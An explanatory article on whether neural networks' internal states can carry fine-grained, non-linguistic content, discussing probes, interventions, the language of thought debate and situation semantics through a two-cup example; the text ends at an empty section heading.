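# Whether the Internal States of Neural Networks Can Have Fine-Grained, Non-Linguistic Content

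## What it means for a network's internal state to represent something

An artificial neural network is a computer system that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Engineers and scientists often say that the numbers inside a network represent things, such as an edge in a picture, the plural form of a noun, or the city of Paris. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a journal issue on representation in brains and machines, Sprevak and Fallon find that researchers in AI, neuroscience and philosophy all use the word "representation" but have not agreed on its meaning.

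Much of machine learning counts any internal state that correlates with something as a representation of it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. Philosophers usually also require that a representation stand for some things and not others, and that it be able to get them wrong. It is disputed whether a network's internal state can represent one situation and not a very similar one, and whether it needs something like the structure of a sentence to do so.

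### Units, layers and activation space

A unit takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. Units at the same stage of processing form a layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the network slightly better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

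A layer of two units is enough to show how this works. Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand on a table, and the network receives two numbers: *r*, the distance in metres of the red cup from the table's left edge, and *b*, the same distance for the blue cup. Each unit subtracts one number from the other and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

*u*₁ = max(0, *r* − *b*)
*u*₂ = max(0, *b* − *r*)

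With the red cup at 0.2 and the blue cup at 0.7, the first unit outputs 0 and the second 0.5. The list of these values, (0, 0.5), is the layer's activation vector. If someone swaps the cups, the vector becomes (0.5, 0).

Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space. Each unit supplies one axis, so a layer of *n* units has an *n*-dimensional activation space (Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). The cups layer's space is a plane, while a layer in a large language model can have thousands of dimensions. Distances in the space can be informative. If the cups move closer together, with red at 0.3 and blue at 0.5, the vector becomes (0, 0.2), which is 0.3 from the original scene's point and about 0.54 from the swapped scene's. In language models, Williams notes, the vectors for "country", "town" and "city"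 might be close together and some distance from a cluster for "income", "payment" and "costs".

The layer also discards information. Red at 0.1 and blue at 0.6 gives (0, 0.5) again, so a later unit that reads only this layer can recover which cup is further left, and by how much, but not where on the table the cups stand. The vector still carries several pieces of information at once: that the red cup is left of the blue one, that the blue cup is right of the red one, that the gap is half a metre, and that the first input number was smaller than the second. The arithmetic doesn't determine which of these the vector represents.

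### Vehicle, content and format

The terms vehicle, content and format help keep the questions apart. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, here the vector (0, 0.5). The content is what the vehicle represents, specified by the conditions under which the vehicle is correct. If the vector represents that the red cup is left of the blue cup, it is correct when the red cup is on the left. Format is how vehicles are built and how they combine.

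Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from a well-known 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, in which features are sometimes parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes things the network detects, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. Someone who reports a "dog feature" may therefore be making either of two claims, which need different evidence. The claim may be about content, for example that an image classifier represents dogs and not merely fluffy-looking things, or about the vehicle, for example that a single unit represents them rather than a direction across hundreds of units.

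A photograph and a written description can be about the same scene in different formats. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani use this comparison to introduce the idea in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*. Comparisons with pictures and words are of limited use inside a computer, though, and in a related journal article they propose to tell formats apart by the computations that a vehicle makes possible. By that standard, the cups layer and an English sentence have very different formats. Given the sentence "the red cup is left of the blue cup", a program can replace "red" with "green". It can't do this with the vector (0, 0.5), because no part of the vector stands for the red cup. Subtracting one such vector from another, however, shows how much the gap between the cups has changed, which can't be done with the sentence.

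A large network may have more than one format. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain several kinds of vehicle. These include directions in activation space and distances between activations, which the network computes when determining how relevant one word is to another. Mallory also thinks the vehicles differ in format. Some are arbitrary labels, like the code numbers for pieces of words. Others vary in step with what they represent, as the column of a thermometer does, and in some cases later operations use relations between vehicles to compute relations between the things they represent. If Mallory is right, there may be no single answer to whether a network has a sentence-like format, and one has to ask about particular parts.

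Mallory distinguishes what a network's weights store from what its activation vectors carry as it processes an input. A model may store in its weights that Paris is the capital of France without using that fact in its current processing. The question about fine-grained content is mainly about the activations.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

If a state's content consists in the conditions under which it is correct, it must be possible for those conditions to fail. It is hard to say what makes such a case an error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use a standard example in which flies trigger a neural state in a frog, and bees occasionally trigger it too. We want to say that the state represents a fly and that the frog is mistaken when a bee triggers it. But if a state represents whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and the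 frog is never mistaken.

Measuring the information in an internal state more carefully does not show whether the state represents the world correctly. Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal sight to someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, so that the wearer reaches left for things on the right. The internal states of both people carry exactly the same amount of information about where things are, because a flipped image is as reliable a guide as an unflipped one to anyone who knows about the flip. The amount of information therefore gives no reason to say that the wearer's visual system has left and right reversed.

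The same problem arises for the cups. If a faulty camera swaps the two measurements, the layer outputs (0.5, 0) while the red cup is on the left. We could say that the vector misrepresents the cups, or that it correctly represents the camera's readings. Both descriptions fit the numbers, and to choose the first we have to hold that the layer's function is to track the cups. Many theories appeal to such a function, which a state can acquire through evolution, training or a designer's intentions.

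### Three senses of "non-linguistic"

Content can be non-linguistic in three senses. It is non-linguistic in subject matter when it is about the world rather than about words. It is non-linguistic in format when the internal state that carries it lacks sentence-like structure, meaning separate, reusable parts that rules combine. It is non-linguistic in expressibility when no sentence of a human language fully states it. People easily confuse these senses, but each can hold without the others.

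If a conventional program stores the formula LeftOf(RedCup, BlueCup), the formula's subject matter is cups, but its format is sentence-like, and English expresses its content without loss. It is disputed whether language models have any content about things in the world. Williams observes that researchers attribute to them representations of places, dates and colours, as well as of word pieces and parts of speech, even though many of these models receive only text.

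A non-linguistic format can also carry linguistic content. A unit whose activation rises steadily with the number of words in a prompt represents that number the way a thermometer represents temperature. Its content is still purely about language, and a sentence such as "The prompt has twelve words so far" states it completely.

Content could be impossible to express in any human language even if it is about words and has the structure of a sentence. Suppose a code has sentence-like formulas, and one of its symbols stands for a pattern of word use that no human language can name or define. A formula that applies this symbol to the word "mat" is about a word and is structured like a sentence, but no human sentence expresses it. This example is hypothetical, but the definitions allow it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes the general possibility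 seriously and suggests that a full record of an AI system's attitudes might need new notation.

So a finding about one sense settles little about the others. For example, a mouse's inner map of its surroundings is about places and is not built like a sentence. Chalmers nonetheless treats it as something that can be true or false, with a content one could specify as a spatial structure. A long enough description in English might still capture the same layout.

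### How finely to specify content

The red cup is to the left of the blue cup in the original scene and to its right in the swapped scene. The table compares how three ways of specifying content treat this difference and two subtler ones.

| Compared with "red is left of blue" | Sets of possible worlds | Situations | Structured propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue is right of red" | same content | same, if "left of" and "right of" name one relation | different |
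| "Red is left of blue, and the kettle is either on or not on" | same content | different | different |
| The swapped scene: "blue is left of red" | different | different | different |

A possible world is a way things could have been, with every question settled. On the coarsest scheme, a content is the set of worlds in which it is correct. "Red is left of blue" picks out all the worlds in which *r* < *b*, and "blue is right of red" picks out all the worlds in which *b* > *r*. These are the same worlds, so the two sentences have the same content. Adding the remark about the kettle excludes no worlds, so it doesn't change the content either. The scheme has worse results in mathematics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) explains, every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so they all have the same content, and anyone who believes that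 1 + 1 = 2 thereby believes that there is no greatest number.

Situations distinguish contents more finely. A situation is a limited part of the world that settles some questions and leaves others open. For example, the tabletop settles where the cups stand but need not settle anything about the kettle. It can therefore make "red is left of blue" correct without doing the same for a longer statement that also mentions the kettle.

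A structured proposition has parts, roughly one for each meaningful part of the sentence that expresses it. One can write the original content as ⟨left of, red cup, blue cup⟩ and its paraphrase as ⟨right of, blue cup, red cup⟩. These are true in exactly the same worlds, but they are different propositions because they contain different relations. The content of the swapped scene, ⟨left of, blue cup, red cup⟩, has the same three parts as the original in a different order.

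"Left of" and "right of" may differ in what they represent, or only in how people express it. Orilia (2022) traces both views to Bertrand Russell. "Above" and "below" seem to differ in meaning and so to stand for two relations. But when an airplane flies over a bird, "the airplane is above the bird" and "the bird is below the airplane" seem to describe only one fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relations adds a reason to doubt that the use of these words could settle the matter. A relation word can be reinterpreted as standing for its converse without changing the truth conditions of the whole statement, as long as the names on either side are reinterpreted to match. For example, if "left of" means *right of*, "red" refers to the blue cup and "blue" refers to the red one, then "red is left of blue" is still true when the red cup is left of the blue one and false when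 the cups are swapped.

Finer-grained content is not necessarily better. Bjerring and Schwarz's *Granularity problems* argues that the reasons against dividing content too coarsely are also reasons against dividing it too finely. Attributing content of the finest grain to a network also requires equally fine-grained evidence. The cups layer behaves the same whether we read (0, 0.5) as "red is left of blue" or as "blue is right of red", so it is hard to see what would justify insisting on one of these readings.

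But every scheme distinguishes the swapped scene from the original, so a network that represents how the cups are arranged must distinguish them too. A list of active concepts doesn't distinguish them, because red, blue, cup and left appear on the list for both scenes. Chalmers similarly points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

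None of these schemes determines the format of the vehicle. A structured proposition has parts, but it takes a further argument to show that a vehicle representing it must have parts too. A thermometer's column can represent that the room is at 20 degrees without having separate parts for the room and the temperature.

### Probes and interventions

Most evidence about what activations represent comes from two methods. One uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off activation vectors. To find out whether a language model encodes grammatical number, for example, researchers record its activations on sentences with singular and plural subjects, train the probe on the activations from some of the sentences, and test it on the rest. The probe is often linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In the cups example, the probe "is *u*₂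 greater than *u*₁?" always detects whether red is on the left.

High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present in a form that a simple probe can extract. It does not show that the network uses the information, or which content the vectors represent. If the left-hand cup always stood on a saucer, a probe for "the red cup is on a saucer" would be just as accurate on the same vectors. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, either. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but not in a form that a linear probe can read.

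An intervention is a change researchers make to an activation to see how later processing and output change. In the grammar example, they erase the information about number, disturb as little else as possible, and check whether verbs still agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner cite 2022 work by Lasri and colleagues in which this erasure damaged the model's ability to produce that agreement, which is good evidence that the model had been using the information. In the cups network, if a later unit's output indicates which cup is on the left, overwriting (0, 0.5) with (0.5, 0) will reverse that output.

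But the report would reverse whether the vector was about the cups or about the two input numbers, so showing that a state has effects does not show what it is about. Experiments on real models can leave the same doubt. Chalmers discusses a method Meng and colleagues used to edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advises visitors to fly to Rome, which looks like a change in what it represents about the tower. But it does not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed something narrower than the intended fact, and more closely tied to particular wordings.

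Combining probing with intervention comes closer to testing for error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether the probe reads the faulty activation as "plural", and then shifting that activation towards "singular". If the model then writes the correct verb, there is some reason to think it had misrepresented the subject. But this inference relies on the assumption that the state's function is to track grammatical number. Without a theory that establishes this function, the state might be only a causal mediator, which passes influence along without representing anything. John Krakauer and William Ramsey, whose paper Sprevak and Fallon summarise, argue that explanations in terms of causal mediators often do as well in neuroscience as explanations that invoke representation.

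Comparing networks does not supply the missing theory either. Some researchers take the similar internal organisation of separately trained models as a sign that the models are converging on one picture of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the similarity is equally consistent with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

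### Five positions on what fixes content

Philosophers and researchers disagree about what, if anything, makes one candidate content of a state like (0, 0.5) the right one. One view, descended from the language of thought hypothesis, holds that fine-grained content needs sentence-like structure. On this view, a state can distinguish contents as finely as structured propositions do only if its vehicle has separate, reusable parts for the cups and for the relation between them. The situation view holds that states represent limited parts of the world, which situation theorists describe with units of information called infons. It therefore allows content finer than a set of worlds without requiring a sentence-like vehicle. Those who appeal to information and training history hold that a state represents what it carries information about and what training has given it the function of tracking.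 Harding has turned this approach into criteria for testing networks. Structural theorists hold that content depends on a match between relations among activation vectors and relations among things in the world, provided that the network's success at its task depends on that match. Defenders of indeterminacy reply that all of these facts together can support several rival contents equally well, with nothing further to decide between them.

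## The case that fine-grained content needs sentence-like structure

According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking uses internal representations built like sentences, out of reusable, meaningful parts. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. Fodor was writing about minds, but the arguments for the hypothesis are also the main reasons to think a neural network needs sentence-like structure to have fine-grained content.

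### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, when many psychologists were taking up neural networks as models of the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn used the hypothesis to argue against these models in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They compared networks with what they called classical systems, such as ordinary computer programs. In a classical system, complex representations literally contain simpler ones, and the content of the whole depends on the contents of the parts and their arrangement. The system's operations also respond to this arrangement. For example, a rule that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into P works whether P and Q are single letters or long formulas.

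A network can make the same inference in a different way. One node, labelled "A and B", might activate another, labelled "A". The first label contains the second, but the first node doesn't contain the second node, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. The argument also applies if each node is really a pattern across a thousand units, because the parts of the pattern need not mean anything.

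The main argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of thinking has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have representations with the same parts, which mean the same in both and combine by the same rules.
4. A network, described only as nodes that activate other nodes, has no such parts.
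5. So a network either leaves systematicity unexplained, or has such parts and operations that respond to them. In the second case it merely implements a classical system, as a microchip implements a program.

An older argument starts from productivity, the ability to think an unlimited number of different thoughts. It holds that a finite brain could do this only by building complex representations out of simpler ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept the argument but don't rely on it, because many of their opponents denied that human abilities are unlimited even in principle. They appeal instead to systematicity, which doesn't require that assumption. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, while a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

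Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that most animal cognition is systematic too. They doubt that any animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They make an exception for signals of special importance, such as the shape of a predator. Vervet monkeys' alarm system seems to be such an exception, since each type of predator triggers its own representation and response. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes its systematicity as thin, because each representation is an independent unit.

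The cups layer illustrates the fourth premise. One of its units, max(0, *b* − *r*), is active when the red cup is on the left, and the other is active when the blue cup is. If we remove the second unit, the layer still registers that red is half a metre to the left of blue, but it outputs 0 for every scene with blue on the left. Fodor and Pylyshyn call minds with such gaps "punctate", and nothing about networks in general prevents these gaps.

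Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider whether a set of features could replace sentence-like parts, and their argument here bears most directly on fine-grained content. Suppose someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. We could represent this belief with the features *John-agent*, *loves*, *Mary-patient*, *Bill-agent*, *hates* and *Sally-patient*. But the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has exactly the same features. Adding more specific features, such as *agent of a loving of Mary*, separates the two beliefs, but the system would then need about as many basic features as there are sentences. If the new features are instead built from reusable parts, the representation has sentence-like structure again.

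### Does the dilemma show that networks lack the content?

One objection is that classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Kenneth Aizawa's version, in which a programmer could make a machine with symbols including "John", "Mary" and "loves" write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that such systems are possible but point out that they need an extra rule restricting where each name can go. Without that rule, the system is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore claim only that classical systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default.

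This weaker claim leaves room for other formats that are systematic by default. We could replace both units in the cups layer with a single unit that outputs *b* − *r* and keeps negative values. It outputs 0.5 for the original scene and −0.5 for the swapped one, and we would have to add something, such as a cut-off at zero, to stop it from responding to one of them. Its output has no separate part for either cup, though. This only works for two particular cups and one relation, whereas a classical system can recombine any names and relations for which it has symbols. But it shows that something other than constituents could explain a systematic pair of abilities. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani cite a 1993 paper in which Chalmers made a similar complaint, accusing Fodor and Pylyshyn of a "lack of imagination" about formats.

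Testing what networks can do does not settle the matter. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A system that stores these as an unstructured list can use all four perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every mind that speaks the language has all four. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing a property of the system of representations. Systematic behaviour could come from a system without that property.

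Many researchers have nonetheless tested behaviour. In the best-known study, in 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on many artificial languages, in which some made-up words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The model then had to interpret new combinations of words in a new language from a few examples. Lake and Baroni concluded that the model had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the model 100 other combinations, varying which words stood for which colours. It interpreted 51 combinations correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none. It had trained on operations that produce between two and eight discs, and it couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times or once.

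These failures come from a small model trained for one task, so they are weak evidence about the large language models of 2026. Millière and Buckner describe mixed results for standard transformers trained on controlled datasets. Such models are almost perfect at using known words in familiar grammatical structures, but in early tests they almost always failed on new structures. Later work traced some of those failures to quirks in the tests' answer format.

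Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion also does not establish that networks lack fine-grained content. Their argument is about what a type of system guarantees. If training happens to give a network both of the cup units, it can distinguish both arrangements, even though nothing guaranteed that it would. Showing that its states still lack the content "red is left of blue" would require a further principle connecting the content of a single state to what else the system can represent.

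### Frege cases and the generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such a principle, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G they can think about, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. If someone seemed to think that the red cup was chipped, and could think about the blue cup, but could not even wonder whether the blue cup was chipped, then by this principle they would not really have the thought about the red cup.

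The constraint makes systematicity a condition for having a thought at all, rather than something that needs explaining. A network with only one of the two cup units would then not be thinking that red is left of blue, even when red is on the left and the unit is active. But the constraint doesn't require sentence-like vehicles. Evans explicitly preferred to describe the structure of a thought in terms of abilities. Thinking that the red cup is chipped exercises an ability to think about the red cup and an ability to think about being chipped, and other thoughts exercise each of these too. A network might have such abilities because reusable symbols produce them, or for some other reason.

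The constraint also probably doesn't apply to all content. A vervet monkey's internal state could represent, correctly or incorrectly, that a leopard is near, even if the monkey can't recombine "leopard" with anything else. Evans himself applied the constraint to conceptual thought and allowed that perception has a different kind of content. So the constraint supports the argument only if the network states in question are supposed to be like thoughts.

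Frege cases provide another argument. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for Venus as seen in the evening and in the morning. As Gottlob Frege observed, someone can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is one. But both beliefs attribute the same property to the same object, and on the usual view of names they are true in the same possible worlds. Structured propositions made up of objects and properties don't distinguish the beliefs either, since both would have the content ⟨being a planet, Venus⟩.

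The language of thought hypothesis offers a simple explanation, which is that the beliefs contain different symbols for the same planet. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that a classical machine responds to the form of its symbols, so even replacing one with a synonym can change what the machine does next. The difference that affects behaviour can therefore lie in the symbols themselves, whether or not we count it as a difference in content.

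But this explanation needs only two vehicles, which need not be sentence-like. Suppose two cameras film the same cup, each connected to its own unit, and someone covers the second camera. The first unit can register that the cup is 0.2 metres from the table's edge while the second registers nothing. The network then has information about "the cup on camera one" but none about "the cup on camera two", although they are the same cup and neither unit's activation has parts. Something similar may happen in language models, since Chalmers reports that methods for editing their stored facts seem to treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

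Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that when someone learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, their beliefs about its brightness, distance and position all change together. This is easy to explain if one symbol appears in all the Hesperus beliefs and another in all the Phosphorus beliefs, because linking the two symbols then links all the beliefs. Frege cases support constituents when the difference recurs across many thoughts in this way, but a single pair of states that the system treats differently is little evidence for them.

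### What recent defenders count as language-like

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, rest their defence on psychological evidence. They draw on studies of perception, child development, animals, social thinking and computer models of learning, and they conclude that a language-like format turns up in all these areas. They don't claim that it is the only format in the mind. The six properties that *The best game in town* treats as characteristic of a language of thought are easiest to see in a formula such as LeftOf(RedCup, BlueCup):

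- *Discrete constituents*: the formula has separate parts.
- *Role-filler independence*: the symbol RedCup is the same whether it comes first or second.
- *Predicate–argument structure*: the formula applies a relation to two things.
- *Logical operators*: the system can form more complex formulas with "not", "or" and "if".
- *Inferential promiscuity*: the formula is available for reasoning about many different subjects.
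- *Abstract content*: RedCup stands for the cup however it looks from a particular angle.

The authors conjecture that these properties tend to occur together, even in thought that doesn't use a natural language. Critics dispute both this clustering and the individual properties. Carey (2023), a developmental psychologist, agrees that some non-linguistic systems have some of the properties but finds no good evidence that animals or infants reason from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human thinking poorly. If Lupyan is right, a network that lacks these properties may still resemble us.

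Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, sets a lower bar, counting a system as language-like if some of its parts play the roles of subjects and predicates, these parts combine into something that plays the role of a simple sentence, and simple sentences combine into complex ones. The system doesn't need words like "all" and "some", and its representations don't have to be digital, meaning made of distinct symbols like the ones and zeros in a computer.

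Piccinini and Fodor disagree on this last point. A classical language of thought is digital, and Piccinini argues that neuroscientific evidence rules it out. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that facts about neurons reveal very little about how thinking is organised. Piccinini replies that representations and procedures need suitable components to process them, so evidence about the brain's components is also evidence about which representations it can use. He concludes that some brain processes, mainly those related to natural language, use representations that share some of its structure. But he holds that these representations are non-digital and that the brain's operations on them also depend on much besides their structure.

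The conclusion is about brains and doesn't carry over directly to artificial networks, which usually run on digital computers. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own point about levels applies to these networks, since the format of a network's representations can differ from that of the chip it runs on. The activation vectors of a language model vary by degrees, and it is an open question whether they have parts that act as subjects and predicates.

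Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, argues that present evidence supports something in between. Researchers have found mechanisms in trained transformers that attach values to variables, a central operation in classical systems. But these mechanisms use regions of activation space that don't always behave like separate memory slots, so whether a symbol stays the same when its role changes is a matter of degree. Millière accepts that such representations have real constituents but warns that calling this a language of thought would make the hypothesis trivial.

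The warning affects the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. If any network with reusable parts counts as implementing a classical system, successful networks may well do so, but that would reveal little about how they work. If implementing a classical system requires strict role-filler independence and operations that respond only to structure, the claim that successful networks do so is more informative, but what Millière describes counts against it. A network could then have constituents without being classical.

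### From the sentence to the vehicle

Suppose researchers establish that a vector is correct exactly when the red cup is left of the blue cup. They will probably state its content with an English sentence, but that does not show that the vector is structured like the sentence. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn reject this inference, since a content can have parts without its vehicle having them.

Philosophers including Paul Churchland and Robert Matthews explain why the inference fails by comparing reports of belief to measurements. If a physicist says that a gas is at 300 kelvin, the number picks out a state of the gas, but the number is not inside the gas. Nothing in the gas corresponds to the number's being even or divisible by three. Some relations between numbers do correspond to something physical. A gas at 300 kelvin is hotter than one at 200 kelvin, and its absolute temperature is one and a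 half times as high. On the Celsius scale, a higher number still means a higher temperature, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. To interpret a measurement, we need to know which features of the numbers correspond to features of the thing measured.

In the same way, a sentence might pick out an internal state without resembling it. Some relations between sentences would correspond to relations between the states they pick out. For example, if two sentences contradict each other, their states should tend to have conflicting effects on behaviour. But a state might not have parts that correspond to the words in the sentence.

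The comparison with measurement undermines the inference from a sentence's structure to the vehicle's structure, but it doesn't show that vehicles lack sentence-like structure. It also doesn't answer the argument from systematicity, which starts from patterns of ability and not from how we write contents down. A single number can measure temperature because the thermal state of a gas in equilibrium varies in a suitably simple way. Similarly, if we can usefully assign a whole family of recombinable sentences to a network's states, something about those states must make the assignment work, and one possibility is that they have constituents.

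Maps suggest that representations can have recombinable parts without being structured like sentences. Imagine a red cup and a blue cup side by side on a table, and a map that shows them with a red counter and a blue counter. The map is accurate if the counters are arranged like the cups. Swapping the counters gives an accurate map of the swapped scene, using the same parts, and anyone who can make one of these maps can make the other. But no symbol on the map means "left of", because the positions of the counters represent that relation. Elisabeth Camp has argued that maps in general have accuracy conditions and recombinable parts, but nothing that works like a predicate. Some philosophers disagree. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, for example, treat a marker at a location as a predicate applied to that place.

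If Camp is right, systematic content doesn't require the subject–predicate structure that Quilty-Dunn et al. and Piccinini look for. It may still require separate, reusable parts, such as the counters. If "sentence-like" means only having such parts and rules for combining them, the map is sentence-like too, so much of the disagreement over maps depends on how broadly the term is defined.

Maps also divide up content differently from sentences. The map of the cups shows a particular distance between them, while the sentence "red is left of blue" leaves the distance open. But the map does not distinguish "red is left of blue" from "blue is right of red", and it has no obvious way to show that one cup or the other is chipped without showing which. A map-like vehicle would therefore be enough to tell the original scene from the swapped one, but not to carry content as fine as a structured proposition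 or to support much logical reasoning.

### Attitudes without a language of thought

Chalmers goes further, holding that we can attribute beliefs and goals to a system without making any claim about the format of its internal states. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Chalmers proposes a wider category, generalized propositional attitudes, whose contents need not be structured like sentences and which may not be beliefs or desires in the everyday sense. Even a thermostat qualifies, since it can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. On this view, we can explain a system in terms of such attitudes without assuming that it has a language of thought or that belief and desire are basic parts of its design.

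Critics answer that attitude reports can hide important differences in mechanism. Suppose two networks both respond "yes" when asked whether the red cup is on the table or the kettle is on. The first stores the whole statement and looks it up. The second stores only that the red cup is on the table and works out the answer with a general circuit for "or". If a researcher erases the stored fact about the cup, the first network will still answer "yes", but the second may not. We couldn't predict this difference from a report that both networks believe the statement, even though the report is correct on Chalmers's broad use of "believe".

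Chalmers replies that a record restricted to active judgments would reveal part of the difference, because the second network retrieves the fact about the cup before it reaches its answer. He also suggests adding the mechanisms behind each attitude to the record, and accepts that descriptions of a system's algorithm often predict its behaviour better than descriptions of its attitudes.

The example also gives the language of thought hypothesis a more limited role. It may explain how the second network reaches its answer, because that network's circuit has to find the two halves of any "or" statement, whatever they are about. This is the kind of structure-sensitive operation that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe. The first network could represent the same thing without any such operation.

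## The case that internal states represent situations

Situation semantics specifies contents more finely than sets of possible worlds do, without requiring any particular format for the states that carry them. The logician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry developed it around 1980 as a theory of natural language. *Situations and attitudes* (Barwise and Perry, 1983) was its first full statement. They thought that meaning begins with regularities in nature, such as the one between smoke and fire, so their account applies to anything that carries information, including a neural network's activation vector.

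### Situations and infons

A situation is a limited part of the world, such as what is going on at a tabletop at noon. As Lindström, in *Jon Barwise and John Perry, Situations and Attitudes*, explains, the facts that hold in a situation make up its whole internal structure. Each fact consists in a relation holding, or not holding, between certain things at a certain place and time. Later versions of the theory, including Keith Devlin's 1991 book *Logic and Information*, call a unit of this form an infon. Leaving out the place and time, we can write some infons for the cups example like this:

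σ₁ = ⟨left of, red cup, blue cup; 1⟩
σ₂ = ⟨left of, blue cup, red cup; 0⟩
σ₃ = ⟨left of, blue cup, red cup; 1⟩
σ₄ = ⟨on, kettle; 1⟩

The last entry is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. A situation *supports* an infon if things there are as the infon specifies. The original scene, with red on the left, supports σ₁ and σ₂, and the swapped scene supports σ₃.

The tabletop supports neither σ₄ nor its opposite, ⟨on, kettle; 0⟩, because the kettle is elsewhere. A complete possible world would have to support one of the two. *Evading the Slingshot* (Perry, 1996) proposes principles for such partial situations. If one situation supports an infon, no situation supports its opposite. If a situation is part of a larger one, the larger one supports everything the smaller one does. So the whole kitchen also supports σ₁ and σ₂, as well as either σ₄ or its opposite. Swapping the cups at one o'clock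 doesn't violate the first principle, because the infons for noon and one o'clock contain different times.

Real situations alone can't serve as contents, because contents can be false. If a faulty camera makes the cups layer output the vector for the swapped scene, the vector can't represent a real situation in which the cups are swapped, because there isn't one. Barwise and Perry therefore also use abstract situations, which are sets of units like those above and may or may not match anything real. The content of the vector (0, 0.5) could then be the collection of all abstract situations that contain σ₁. The vector is correct if one of these matches a real situation.

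### Constraints

Writing contents as infons doesn't explain how anything comes to have those contents. *Situations, constraints and channels (update of chapter 4)* calls it futile to merely restate an ordinary truth-conditional theory in this notation. Situation theory adds an account of constraints, the regularities that let one situation carry information about another. Roughly, one type of situation involves another if every actual situation of the first type is part of an actual situation of the second. Lindström's examples are that kissing involves touching, by necessity; that smoke means fire, by natural law; and that the word "smoke" means smoke, by convention.

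When the camera works, a constraint connects the network to the table. Whenever the layer outputs (0, 0.5), the red cup is half a metre to the left of the blue one. Anyone who knows this constraint can learn about the cups from the vector. If the camera swaps its measurements, the constraint fails and the vector no longer carries that information, but the constraint alone gives no reason to call the vector wrong.

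Some regularities are accidental, as when the left-hand cup always happens to stand on a saucer. Barwise and Perry distinguish constraints built into the natural order from regularities that merely happen to hold, but Lindström doesn't find the distinction very informative. Fred Dretske's theory of content, which also starts from lawful regularities, needs a similar distinction.

The theory does explain how internal states and their contents can vary independently. Lindström gives the example of two people, Jon and John, who both believe that a bear is coming towards Jon. Jon would say "A bear is coming towards me" and John would say "A bear is coming towards him", so they are in different mental states with the same content. The difference in their states may explain why they act differently. Two people who each think "I am Napoleon", on the other hand, share a mental state but believe different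 things.

Networks can differ in the same way. Suppose two copies of the cups network watch the table from opposite sides, and there is a window to the left of the first camera. When the first copy outputs (0, 0.5), the red cup is nearer the window, but when the second copy outputs the same vector, the blue cup is nearer. A vector's content therefore depends partly on how the network is connected to its surroundings, and can't be determined from the numbers alone.

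### The slingshot

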